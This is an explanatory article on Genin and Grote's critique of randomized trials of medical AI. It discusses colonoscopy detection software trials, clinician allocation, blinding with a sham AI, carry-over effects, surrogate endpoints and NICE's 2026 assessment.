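# Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote's Methodological Critique of Randomized Trials for Medical AI

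## What the paper argues and the trials it examined

*Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, published in the journal *Philosophy of Medicine* in May 2021, is about how to test artificial intelligence (AI) that helps doctors make decisions. The philosophers Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote, both then at the University of Tübingen in Germany, were joint first authors. Many researchers already wanted randomized controlled trials (RCTs) of medical AI, which assign participants by chance to an intervention or a comparison group. Genin and Grote want them too, but they argue that randomization and control are necessary, not sufficient, for an unbiased estimate of an AI tool's average effect, because many distortions arise after patients are assigned.

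### What randomization secures

Take a patient who is about to have a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, an endoscopist, looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyzes the video and marks suspected polyps on the screen. Write Y(1) for the result if the endoscopist works with the software and Y(0) for the result without it, counting 1 if the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma and 0 if not. The effect of the software on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe that difference directly, since the same examination cannot take place both ways. A trial aims instead at the average treatment effect,

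E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over all the patients in question. If endoscopists would find an adenoma in 30% of them with the software and in 24% without it, the average treatment effect is 6 percentage points.

Comparing patients who happened to get the software with patients who did not can give a badly wrong estimate of the software's effect. Older people have more adenomas, so if a clinic used the software mainly for its older patients, detection would look better with the software even if it did nothing. Random assignment makes a patient's group statistically independent of age, illness and income. The difference between the two group averages is then an unbiased estimate, meaning that over many repetitions of the trial it would average out to the true effect. Chance can still make the estimate from a single trial inaccurate, and often does when the trial is small.

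All this assumes that the results in the comparison group are values of Y(0), the outcome of ordinary unaided work. Suppose endoscopists who know the software is off compensate by inspecting more slowly, and find adenomas in 27% of patients instead of 24%. The trial then estimates an effect of 3 percentage points when the true effect is 6, and recruiting ten times as many patients would only make that wrong estimate more precise. Genin and Grote give a parallel case from drug trials, in which doctors compensate patients on placebo with extra therapy and so hide part of the drug's benefit.

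Such a trial lacks internal validity, because its estimate of the effect is wrong even for its own participants. External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places and times. A faultless trial in one university hospital could establish the 6 points there without showing what would happen in a district clinic.

Philosophers were debating RCTs long before anyone used them to test medical AI, mostly over whether they belong at the top of medicine's hierarchy of evidence. Peter Urbach, in papers of 1985 and 1993, and John Worrall, in 2002 and 2007, questioned the rationale for randomizing at all. One such worry is that chance does not guarantee balance between any particular pair of groups, and that researchers who know which factors matter could balance them on purpose. The usual answer is that unbiasedness is a property of the procedure over many repetitions, not a guarantee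 of balance in each trial. Nancy Cartwright in 2007, and the economist Angus Deaton with Cartwright in 2018, raised the separate concern that an average effect in one population may be a poor guide to the effect in another.

Genin and Grote mostly stay out of this dispute. They assume that RCTs are superior and turn to the problems that arise after randomization, which Deaton and Cartwright had cataloged but philosophers of science had otherwise neglected. In the introduction, they claim that randomization itself is necessary for an unbiased estimate. Later they write, more carefully, that assignment must be statistically independent of patients' initial prognosis, and that randomizing is at least sometimes enough to achieve this. This weaker claim leaves room for other methods and is enough for the rest of their argument.

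Han, Acosta and colleagues point out in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024) that a rival design exists for one narrow task, comparing diagnostic accuracy on still images. Researchers can have the same patients' scans read both ways, which removes confounding altogether. Colonoscopy does not allow this, because endoscopists typically remove growths when they find them.

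### The studies that prompted the call for trials

In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues published an algorithm that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Many announcements of "expert level" diagnosis followed, and most of the studies behind them used the same method. Researchers trained a deep neural network on images labeled by medical professionals, measured its accuracy on a benchmark set labeled by some external standard, and then asked a few clinical experts to classify the benchmark images. If the network did about as well as the experts, or better, the researchers considered it validated.

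Genin and Grote draw on two meta-analyses to list seven criticisms of this kind of study. The comparison is unfair because a clinician in practice also has the patient's account, health records and other tests to go on. It is irrelevant, partly because diagnostic accuracy is only a surrogate for patient outcomes, and partly because comparing doctors with a machine reveals little about a tool meant to assist them. It is unreliable because the studies used a median of only four experts. It is unrealistic because the researchers worked retrospectively and outside real clinical settings. Few of the studies were RCTs, and virtually none were double blind. Most did not follow reporting standards, so readers could not learn, for example, what data the AI was trained on. In many studies, the researchers made claims for the AI that their statistics did not support.

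Better image studies could fix much of this. Researchers could recruit more experts, give them the records and publish the training data. But image studies cannot show how using the software changes a doctor's decisions about real patients, which is a strong reason to run trials. An early example also gave reason for caution about the contests between AI and doctors. In 2017, Erping Long and colleagues reported that an AI system for childhood cataracts outperformed doctors. When Haotian Lin and colleagues ran an RCT in eye clinics two years later, the AI was less accurate than senior consultants.

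### Seven trials, few doctors

In 2020, the cardiologist Eric Topol could find only seven completed RCTs in real clinical settings. Genin and Grote review those seven, which include Lin's. Five concerned endoscopy, one cataracts, and one low blood pressure during surgery. Six took place in China, all within four hospitals. Most enrolled many patients but very few clinicians. One trial had four clinicians, three had six and one had eight; Genin and Grote could not determine the number for the blood pressure trial. They often could not tell how the researchers had assigned clinicians to groups, whether the same clinician treated patients in both, or whether the groups were similar in experience. Only one trial, the CADe-DB study by Pu Wang and colleagues, was double blind; it used a sham AI to keep the endoscopists from knowing which patients had the real one.

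The count of seven depends on the definition used. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a 2019 survey, also lists an RCT of software that interprets recordings of the baby's heart rate during labor. That trial found no improvement in outcomes for mothers or babies.

The results of the seven trials looked good on the whole. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for several of them. In a trial of 704 patients by Dexin Gong and colleagues, endoscopists found adenomas in 16% of patients with AI and in 8% without. Jing-Ran Su and colleagues reported 28.9% with AI and 16.5% without among 623 patients. In the blood pressure trial, by Marije Wijnberge and colleagues, the average depth of low pressure over time fell from 0.44 to 0.10 mmHg. Ceccarelli and colleagues rate all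 three trials at low risk of bias under the standard Cochrane tool, which covers randomization, deviations from the intended intervention, missing data, measurement and selective reporting. None of these categories specifically addresses the mix of doctors in each group, so a low-risk rating doesn't necessarily resolve Genin and Grote's questions about a trial.

Lin's trial compared an AI with clinicians, while the other six tested AIs that assist them. Genin and Grote divide these six using a distinction from Gong's team. In a technical intervention, the AI does a job that equipment might otherwise do. Gong's system gets the endoscopist to slow down and avoid blind spots, a system by Lianlian Wu and colleagues monitors blind spots in examinations of the upper digestive tract, and Wijnberge's warns of falling blood pressure. In a cognitive intervention, the AI does the job of an expert clinician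 by supplying a diagnostic judgment, and the doctor has to decide how much weight to give it. Genin and Grote put the three polyp-detection trials, two by Wang's team and one by Su's, in this second group.

The paper focuses on the cognitive group because those trials raise the full range of problems. A doctor may try to outdo a diagnostic algorithm, or relax and rely on it, but is much less likely to feel competitive toward a timer.

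The groups overlap more than their labels suggest. Su's system paced the endoscopist as well as identifying polyps, and Genin and Grote themselves describe it alongside Gong's. Wijnberge's early warning is a prediction that someone in the operating room must weigh, which seems close to Genin and Grote's definition of a cognitive intervention. Ceccarelli and colleagues class it as predictive decision support. Concerns about how doctors react to an AI's opinion therefore probably apply to more than the three tools the paper singles out.

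### Why better reporting is not enough

Two guidelines for reporting AI trials came out in 2020. SPIRIT-AI extends an existing standard for protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI extends the matching standard for reports of finished trials. They encourage researchers to specify the model's architecture and training and to put the source code in a public repository. Researchers must also describe the AI intervention, the clinical setting and how clinicians interacted with the system, and should detail cases in which the AI failed or misled someone.

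Genin and Grote welcome all of this, but the guidelines explicitly do not prescribe methods. A report could state clearly that the more experienced endoscopists had worked with the software and the less experienced ones without it. Readers would then know that experience and software use were confounded, but they would have no way to separate their effects.

Still, the two tasks overlap more than this contrast implies. Much of Genin and Grote's criticism of the seven trials is that the published reports omit how clinicians were distributed, and a stricter reporting rule would help with that. The word "blind" can also mislead. They call the 2019 trial by Wang's team single-blind, while *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes what appears to be the same trial as open and non-blinded. More recent guidance, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized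 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), recommends reporting the blinding status of participants, researchers, outcome assessors and analysts separately, and stating plainly when blinding is impossible.

Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that most of the 41 RCTs they reviewed did not fully follow accepted reporting guidelines. The review by Han and colleagues included 63 trials published since the start of 2021, and only 12 of them cited the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline.

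### The trial literature since then

There are now many more trials to judge, though the number depends on a reviewer's inclusion criteria. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) covered the early years, and *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) covered only that specialty.

| Review | What it included | Literature up to | RCTs | Favorable main result |
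|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | AI-assisted tools against conventional care | July 2021 | 39 | 77% |
| Han and colleagues | Nonlinear models built into patient care | November 2023 | 86 | 81% |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | AI in real-world care, including chatbots for patients | January 2026 | 54 | 74% |
| Ong and colleagues | Cardiovascular care only | April 2026 | 31 | 71% |

These totals overlap, so adding them up would count some trials twice. Ceccarelli and colleagues searched a longer period than Han and colleagues but found fewer trials, so their searches and selection rules must have differed. Gastroenterology accounts for 37 of the 86 trials in Han's set, and four groups ran 24 of those 37.

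Registries give much larger numbers, but they count registered studies, many of which have no published results. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) identified 8,532 AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026, with a median enrollment of 193. About 30.5% of them, or roughly 2,600, were randomized. The counts include studies in which AI only analyzed the data afterward. The randomized share fell from about 33% in 2018–2019 to 26% in 2021–2023 and had recovered to roughly 34% by 2025. There are already reviews specifically of generative AI trials, such as *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, which covers 73 RCTs with a median of 100 participants.

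Reviews of AI trials give mixed results on the weaknesses that worried Genin and Grote. Han and colleagues found that 63% of the trials they reviewed ran at a single center. Cardiology has done better, with 58% of the trials in Ong and colleagues' review running at more than one center, although 87% stayed within one country. Blinding remains rare. Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026), in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, examined 84 trials of AI-based digital health tools. Some 64% were open-label, meaning that everyone knew who was getting the AI, another 23% did not report on blinding, and 6% were double blind. About a sixth of the 84 trials had no comparison group. Ceccarelli and colleagues rated 16 of their 54 RCTs at low risk of bias, 26 as raising some concerns and 12 at high risk.

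The share of favorable results is high in every row of the table. The tools may work, but the high share could also come from unpublished failures, as Han and colleagues suggest, or from the biases that Genin and Grote describe. Success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. What the trials counted as success also matters. In Han and colleagues' review, 46 of 86 trials had diagnostic yield or performance as their main endpoint. In Ong and colleagues' review, most of the significant benefits were in intermediate steps of care, and 65% of the trials followed patients for less than a year. For clinical events, Ong and colleagues pooled trials of image-based decision support and found a 26% lower risk of major cardiovascular events than with routine care (95% confidence interval 4% to 42%), but they rated the certainty of evidence for all their pooled outcomes as low or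 very low. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another review from 2026, similarly found good evidence that these systems change what clinicians do and much weaker evidence that patients fare better.

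## Assigning clinicians to AI assistance and blinding them to it

Researchers testing diagnostic AI have to consider which clinician uses it, whereas researchers testing a drug can usually ignore who gives it to the patient. With diagnostic AI, the patient's result depends on both the software and the clinician using it.

### The physician effect

Genin and Grote use the term "physician effect" for an individual clinician's influence on a patient's outcome, apart from the treatment under study. It can distort an AI trial in two ways. Skilled clinicians get better results with or without AI, so a group that happens to contain more of them will look better. Experience may also change how much a clinician gains from AI advice.

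Genin and Grote's evidence on clinicians' experience comes from Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. In that study, 302 people in 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, diagnosed batches of 28 images of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with one form of support. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw a neural network's probability for each of seven diagnoses. The least experienced participants changed their first answer in 26.0% of cases and the experts in 14.7%. The researchers judged participants' confidence by how fast they answered. Even when confident, novices tended to accept advice that contradicted them. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure and nothing measurable when they were confident (−0.7 points, 95% confidence interval −6.8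 to 5.4).

Genin and Grote report that confident experts did worse with AI, but the interval runs from a clear loss to a clear gain, which is too wide to support that claim. Another part of the same study gives better evidence that AI can mislead experts. When the researchers altered the network's output to favor a wrong diagnosis, participants at every level of experience lost accuracy.

These results are from 2020 and come from people looking at pictures on a website, assisted by an image classifier that was right about 80% of the time on its benchmark, so they are a poor guide to how dermatologists work with current systems. But they show that the average effect of an AI tool can depend on who uses it, which makes errors in allocating clinicians hard to correct afterward. Extra senior clinicians in the AI group raise its detection rate regardless of the software, but they may also have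 less to gain from it. Unless the researchers report how experience was distributed across the groups, a reader cannot tell whether the trial overstates or understates the tool's benefit.

### Randomizing clinicians or patients

One remedy is to randomize the clinicians, so that each works either always or never with AI. Genin and Grote object that the usual trial has too few clinicians for this. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior endoscopists, who all examine the same number of patients, and three of the six get the software. Seniors find adenomas in 35% of patients and juniors in 25%, and the software has no effect on either rate. There are 20 ways to choose the three who get it.

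| Seniors in the AI group | Ways this can happen | Detection with AI | Detection without AI | False gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 35.0% | 25.0% | +10.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 31.7% | 28.3% | +3.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 28.3% | 31.7% | −3.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 25.0% | 35.0% | −10.0 |

Three seniors cannot split evenly between two groups, so every allocation gives a false gap. The gaps average out to zero over the 20 allocations, so this is chance imbalance and not bias in the strict sense. But in a single trial, the typical error (the standard deviation of the gap) is about 4.5 points, not far below the 6-point effect in the earlier colonoscopy example. Adding patients would not reduce this error. With 500 patients per group, an analyst who ignored the clinicians and treated every patient as independent would even find the 10-point gap highly significant.

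Researchers could recruit four senior and four junior endoscopists and randomly assign two of each to the AI group. This balances seniority, but senior endoscopists also differ from one another, and researchers can't compare one endoscopist's results with and without the software because each works in only one group.

Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to physicians first and then randomize each physician-patient pair. If each of the six endoscopists examines 200 patients, about half of them with AI, seniors and juniors each contribute almost equally to both groups. Both groups in the example would then average 30%, apart from chance differences between patients. Each endoscopist also serves as their own control, so researchers can see whether juniors gain more than seniors. Physicians are assigned before randomization because staff who already knew which patients would get the software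 could steer them to particular colleagues.

Genin and Grote describe the scheme as fairly standard in drug trials. Among the early AI trials, the unblinded trial that Pu Wang's team published in 2019 came close to it. Its eight endoscopists ranged from juniors who had done 100 to 500 colonoscopies to seniors who had done more than 20,000. An assistant randomized each patient just before the examination.

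### What clinicians carry from one patient to the next

The drawback of this scheme is that the same clinician treats both groups. An endoscopist who has seen the software mark flat polyps behind folds may start looking there when it is off. If that raises unaided detection from 24% to 26% while detection with the software stays at 30%, the measured effect will be 4 percentage points instead of 6.

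Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one patient's assignment affects another patient's result. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) study it in judges who see a computer-generated risk score in only some cases. They argue that people who decide many cases like to be consistent, so a judge who gets the score only some of the time may ignore it. In their simplest model, a judge follows the score only if the share of past cases that came with one exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 60% and a trial provides scores for half the cases, the judge will soon disregard them and the estimated effect will fall to about zero. The same judge would follow every score if the court adopted the tool for all cases.

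A formula for the size of the error comes from Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (this Wang is Maggie Wang, not the endoscopist). Their target is the effect of assisting every decision compared with assisting none. Let μ be the probability that the software is right about a yes-or-no decision, and p the share of decisions that the trial assists. Let β be the increase in the probability of following the advice that comes from long, constant exposure, on top of any immediate increase. In a long trial that randomizes each decision, the bias is then

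−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β.

Suppose software is right 90% of the time and a trial provides it for half of clinicians' decisions. Assistance makes clinicians 10 points more likely to agree with the software at once, and another 10 points more likely with full exposure. Assisting every decision would raise the share of correct decisions by 16 points, but the trial would show an increase of only 12 because its clinicians get half the exposure. Alert fatigue causes the opposite error. Clinicians tire less of a fallible system when it runs for half their patients than when it runs for all of them, so the trial overstates the software's benefit.

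The size of these effects in practice is less clear. Researchers on the court trial that Raji and Liu use as their main example tested for spillover between cases and found none, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak, as Wang and Baiocchi note. Few other researchers have looked for such effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions, more than half of them in medicine and three quarters in laboratory or written-case settings. Researchers randomized decision-makers in 69% of the trials and individual decisions in 19%. They examined the effects of repeated exposure in only 18.6%.

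Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some clinicians always have the software, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. This removes the bias but requires many clinicians. In their simulations of growing reliance on the software, the design had a smaller total error than decision-by-decision randomization only with more than about 830 decision-makers when β was 10 points, or about 175 when β was 20 points. Genin and Grote's scheme is still the better choice for trials with only a few clinicians, like the early ones. Researchers can check for carry-over by seeing whether the comparison patients' results drift as the trial goes on.

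*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants influence one another. If colleagues trade tips about the software, that may mean randomizing whole hospitals, which is more feasible for larger projects.

### Competition and observation

Even with perfect allocation, clinicians usually know when the software is on. This can lead to the John Henry effect, in which members of a comparison group work harder because they feel they are competing with the intervention group. The effect is named after a railroad worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill and worked himself to death. The endoscopists in the earlier example showed this effect when they slowed down because the software was off.

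Effort can change in the AI group as well. Pu Wang's team worried that endoscopists using the software might become more vigilant out of a "competitive spirit", or might relax and rely on it. Genin and Grote treat this as a kind of John Henry effect, although here the intervention group changes its behavior. Extra vigilance would make the software look better than it is, and relaxation would make it look worse. In the 2019 trial, the team compared how long endoscopists spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Excluding time spent on biopsies, withdrawal took an average of 6.18 minutes with the software and 6.07 without (p = 0.15). The similar times are mildly reassuring, but people can concentrate harder without taking longer.

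If endoscopists cannot tell which patients have the real software, their extra effort should affect both groups equally. Blinding then turns the John Henry effect into a Hawthorne effect, a change in behavior caused by knowing that one is being observed. If being watched adds 3 points to detection in both groups, bringing the rates to 27% and 33%, the difference is still 6 points.

The software may add less when endoscopists are being watched, because careful inspection and software may find some of the same polyps. The watched rates might then be 27% without the software and 31% with it. The trial would correctly estimate the 4-point gain for watched endoscopists but underestimate the gain in everyday practice, which is 6 points. Genin and Grote make the general point that blinding can protect internal validity here while leaving a threat to external validity. Blinding also doesn't help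 with the physician effect, since a senior endoscopist who doesn't know whether the software is on still has a senior's skill.

### The sham AI trial

Double-blind AI trials are rare, and Genin and Grote give most attention to CADe-DB, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*. The endoscopist worked from an ordinary screen. A second monitor, which only an observing senior endoscopist could see, showed the output of either the real CADe system or a sham. The observer used a laser pointer to show the endoscopist every alert. The sham placed its alert boxes on things that look like polyps, such as bubbles, feces, undigested debris and wrinkled tissue.

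The researchers analyzed 484 patients in the CADe group and 478 in the sham group. The adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, was 34% in the CADe group and 28% in the sham group, a difference of about 6.5 points before rounding. The odds ratio was 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

Genin and Grote praise the team's concern about bias but call the design counterproductive. They argue that it compares AI assistance with "algorithmic sabotage" instead of with no assistance. An endoscopist who keeps checking bubbles may miss a real polyp elsewhere on the screen, which would lower the control group's detection rate and exaggerate the benefit of the software. It would also expose patients to needless risk. Wang and colleagues reported no complications, but an overlooked adenoma would not show up as a complication of the procedure.

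A defender of the sham could reply that real software interrupts people too. If the comparison group had no alerts, the two groups would differ in the number of interruptions, the presence of an observer and the endoscopist's expectations, as well as in the information from the alerts. The sham keeps the other differences small enough to isolate the effect of the information, much as some drug trials use a placebo with side effects. A false alert might even help by making the endoscopist look again at a patch of bowel.

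The defense works for one scientific question, whether the placement of the alerts matters. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the software wants to know whether it improves on ordinary colonoscopy, and the sham is a poor comparison for that. The sham also cannot match the real system in every respect. In the 2019 trial, the software raised 39 false alarms in 522 examinations, against 498 polyps found. At those rates, a sham that interrupted as often as the real system would have to raise about fourteen times as many false alarms. If nearly every alert marked a bubble, an endoscopist might well guess which system was running, and the sham would no longer keep the trial blind.

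The results of the two trials do not readily fit the explanation that the sham exaggerated the benefit. In the unblinded 2019 trial, endoscopists found adenomas in 29.1% of patients with the software and 20.3% without it, a gap of 8.8 points. If misleading alerts had inflated the later result, the gap in CADe-DB would be expected to be larger, but it was smaller. The sham group's 28% was also well above the 20.3% that endoscopists achieved in 2019 without alerts, whereas misleading alerts would be expected to lower detection.

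But comparing separate trials cannot isolate the effect of the sham alerts. The patients came at different times, and the second trial took place at a branch of the original hospital. A senior observer was present in both groups of CADe-DB, which may have raised the comparison group's rate by more than the false alerts lowered it. Extra vigilance may also have inflated the 2019 result. Chance alone could explain the difference between the trials. The odds ratio in 2019 was 1.61, and the ratio between the two trials' odds ratios is about 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. Measuring the effect of the sham would require randomizing patients between sham alerts and no alerts, which would be hard to justify to the patients.

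### Other comparison groups

Genin and Grote suggest several replacements for the sham, and each of them changes the question that the trial can answer.

In what Genin and Grote call a Turing-style design, the alerts come either from the software or from a human clinician watching the video in another room, and the endoscopist does not know which. Both groups get real help, so the trial shows whether AI is better than a human assistant but not whether it is better than no assistance. The endoscopist could also recognize the software by its speed. One version of the CADe software displays its alerts with a delay of about 23 milliseconds, far faster than a person can react. Researchers could slow the software down to match a human, but then they would be testing a worse product.

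They therefore propose adding a third group of patients whose endoscopists have no extra help, which would answer the hospital's question directly. Trials with several groups are feasible. *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system* reports a colonoscopy trial with four parallel groups, which tested polyp detection together with software that monitors withdrawal speed. But nobody can blind endoscopists to the absence of alerts, so the John Henry effect can return in the group meant to show ordinary care. A trial with all three groups would still give some idea of how much this matters.

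A trial could also compare endoscopists who have AI with endoscopists supervised by a senior colleague. Genin and Grote admit that this is a severe test, since the software would have to do better than two clinicians working together. The test is less severe if the supervisor stays silent, because the endoscopist then feels the pressure of being watched but gets no help finding polyps.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence empowers the second-observer strategy for colonoscopy*, compared the CADe system with a human observer who did point out suspected polyps. They analyzed 1,261 patients at four centers in China, examined by eight experienced endoscopists. The observer at each center was a trainee who had done 100 to 500 colonoscopies and marked suspected polyps with a laser pointer. Endoscopists found 0.42 adenomas per colonoscopy with the software and 0.35 with the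 trainee (p = 0.034). The ADR was nearly the same, at 25.8% and 24.0% (p = 0.464). Both results can hold because the ADR counts a patient once, however many adenomas the endoscopist finds. The human observers also raised more false alarms than the software, 191 against 122.

This is an easier test than the one Genin and Grote had in mind, because it compares the software with help from a trainee rather than a senior colleague. The endoscopists also knew which kind of help they had, so competition could have affected the result. The trial had no unassisted group, so it cannot show how much either form of help adds to ordinary practice. A hospital that already has trainees watching might conclude that the software helps endoscopists find somewhat more adenomas but doesn't clearly increase the number of patients in whom they find any.

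In Genin and Grote's last suggestion, the AI assists with every patient but the researchers randomize how much it helps, for instance by reducing the number of alerts. All the clinicians expect assistance, so all are equally exposed to competition with the machine, and none has to check deliberately false alerts. The trial compares more assistance with less. Genin and Grote do not discuss the risk that missing alerts can also mislead. An endoscopist who trusts the software may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the bowel is clear, and then do worse than with no software. The trial would then overstate the AI's benefit, as they fear the sham did. The researchers would also be withholding warnings about polyps that the system had detected, which is hardly easier to defend than showing false ones.

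In *Randomised controlled trials in medical AI*, a companion paper published two weeks before the joint one, Grote (2021) argues that AI trials need different methods from drug trials and that these methods raise their own ethical problems. Grote discusses these problems under the headings of clinical equipoise, informed consent and fairness. Equipoise is genuine uncertainty among experts about which group will get the better care. It was easy to claim for CADe against ordinary colonoscopy in 2018, when CADe-DB began, but it is much harder to claim for deliberately misleading alerts against ordinary colonoscopy. Consent is also awkward because, although patients can agree in advance to the chance of a sham, the endoscopist has to carry out the examination without knowing whether the alerts are meant to help.

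## Choosing outcomes and tracing how AI changed care

A drug acts on the patient's body, but diagnostic software can help a patient only if it changes a clinician's diagnosis, the new diagnosis changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better. Genin and Grote therefore call such software "causally upstream of treatment". A clinician may ignore its advice, or follow it and still give the same treatment.

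### Why trials measure detection

Take a hypothetical trial in which AI changes the diagnosis of 10% of patients. Doctors then change the treatment of 30% of those patients, and the new treatment averts a bad outcome, such as a late-stage cancer, for 20% of the patients who get it. The gain across all patients is

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. If 5.0% of patients have the bad outcome without AI, the trial has to detect a fall to 4.4%. For an 80% chance of doing so with a two-sided 5% test, researchers need about 19,500 patients in each group. To detect a rise in ADR from 28% to 34%, they need about 930. The larger trial may also have to follow its patients for years, while an endoscopist knows within days whether a polyp was an adenoma. The numbers get worse quickly as the chain weakens. If doctors act on 20% of the changed diagnoses instead of 30%, the gain falls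 to 0.4 points and the trial needs about 45,000 patients per group.

This gives researchers a reason to use a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as diagnostic accuracy that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients. Genin and Grote accept that accuracy has some value of its own, because a correct diagnosis can spare a patient a long series of further tests. But the calculation above leaves out harm. If the new treatment also harms 5% of the patients who get it, the net gain is 0.45 points. If it harms 25%, patients are worse off on average, even though diagnostic accuracy improves by the same amount.

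### Very small polyps

In both trials by Pu Wang's team that Genin and Grote discuss, CADe increased the detection of small and very small polyps, whose importance for preventing cancer is debatable. Genin and Grote think these detections are highly likely to lead to harmful interventions, "from biopsy to chemotherapy". Finding a tiny adenoma seems unlikely to lead to chemotherapy, which doctors give for cancer. The more likely consequences are an extra polyp removal, a laboratory test and an earlier repeat colonoscopy.

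The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments and devices to adopt. A clinical expert quoted in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) estimated that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer. At that rate, removing 1,000 more of them would prevent less than one cancer.

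The usual reply is that most colorectal cancers start as polyps, that small adenomas can grow, and that higher ADRs are associated with fewer cancers after colonoscopy. NICE's experts doubted that this association carries over to AI. The evidence is observational and predates CADe, and they thought the association probably reflected better technique, which brings more of the bowel wall into view. Software can only mark what the camera already shows. CADe should help if patients in those studies had fewer cancers because endoscopists removed more small adenomas. But if it was because careful endoscopists also missed fewer dangerous growths, there is much less reason to expect a benefit from raising ADR with software.

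### The review behind the NHS decision

NICE's decision drew on a review that Downes, Dadswell and colleagues later published as *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (2026). They covered 52 studies, 43 of them on CADe, and analyzed each product separately. Every product had a higher pooled ADR than colonoscopy without CADe. Risk ratios in the randomized trials ranged from 1.02 to 1.36, although two of the results were not statistically significant. Examinations took at most one or two minutes longer.

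The results are less clear for advanced adenomas, which are usually at least 10 mm across or look more dangerous under the microscope. NICE's *Assessment report overview* (2025) gives both sets of results for four products.

| Product | Any adenoma, with and without CADe | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Advanced adenoma, with and without CADe | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD EYE | 50.4%, 43.0% | 1.17 (1.11–1.24) | 9.9%, 8.5% | 1.18 (0.98–1.44) |
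| ENDO-AID | 53.9%, 42.6% | 1.25 (1.16–1.35) | 10.9%, 8.8% | 1.12 (0.86–1.45) |
| ENDOANGEL | 21.0%, 15.4% | 1.36 (1.04–1.78) | 3.2%, 2.4% | 1.35 (0.64–2.82) |
| GI Genius | 53.6%, 47.0% | 1.18 (1.07–1.30) | 17.9%, 17.8% | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |

The advanced-adenoma result for GI Genius comes from 9,683 patients, and its confidence interval rules out a relative improvement of more than 8%. That fits the worry that software mainly adds low-risk findings. The other three intervals are too wide to show whether those products find more advanced adenomas. The estimate for CAD EYE is about the same for advanced adenomas as for all adenomas.

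None of the studies had data on later cancers or deaths. Downes and colleagues accept that any reduction in these is inferred from the older link between ADR and cancer. They found no clear sign that CADe increased complications, but it was often unclear how closely the studies' researchers had looked for them. They also identified at least 16 trials due to finish by 2022 that had no apparent publication by January 2025, so the published results may be too favorable.

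Downes and colleagues describe all the CADe studies as unblinded, but this is wrong about at least one of them, CADe-DB, the double-blind trial with the sham AI. The assessment for NICE lists a sham system as that trial's comparison, yet its text says that the intervention required endoscopists to be aware of it.

The assessors appear to have pooled CADe-DB with five other trials of the same product, EndoScreener, since the patients in the six trials add up to the pooled total of 4,663. One of the five is the 2023 trial in which trainees helped the comparison group by pointing out polyps. CADe-DB and the 2023 trial supplied nearly half of the patients, but neither compared the software with ordinary colonoscopy, as the assessors wanted. The trainees' help probably made the software look less useful, and if Genin and Grote are right, the sham alerts in CADe-DB made it look more useful. The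 pooled risk ratio of 1.24 may still be about right, but it combines results from three different comparisons.

In March 2026, NICE allowed the NHS to use six CADe products for four years while the companies collect more evidence. The permission excludes patients with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises cancer risk. NICE restricted four other products to research, along with all software that judges whether a polyp is dangerous. The companies behind the six products must report ADR by polyp type and size, cancers that appear after colonoscopy, and effects on clinical management.

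NICE's economic analysis shows how a surrogate can shape a decision. No trial had measured cancers prevented, so the assessors multiplied the published sensitivity of ordinary colonoscopy by each product's ADR ratio. For products without separate results for advanced adenomas, this probably overstated the benefit in detecting those adenomas, which matter most. The model also left out the extra follow-up for patients who reach a threshold such as five polyps. Even so, each product had only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective at NICE's usual threshold.

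NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* names well-conducted RCTs as the preferred evidence for comparing treatments. These trials may become harder to run once hospitals use the software routinely, because fewer endoscopists will want to work without it.

Downes and colleagues describe the guidance on CADe from professional societies and health agencies as mixed, and found none recommending software for judging polyps. Without data on cancers, a panel's verdict probably depends on how much it trusts ADR and how concerned it is about the extra procedures.

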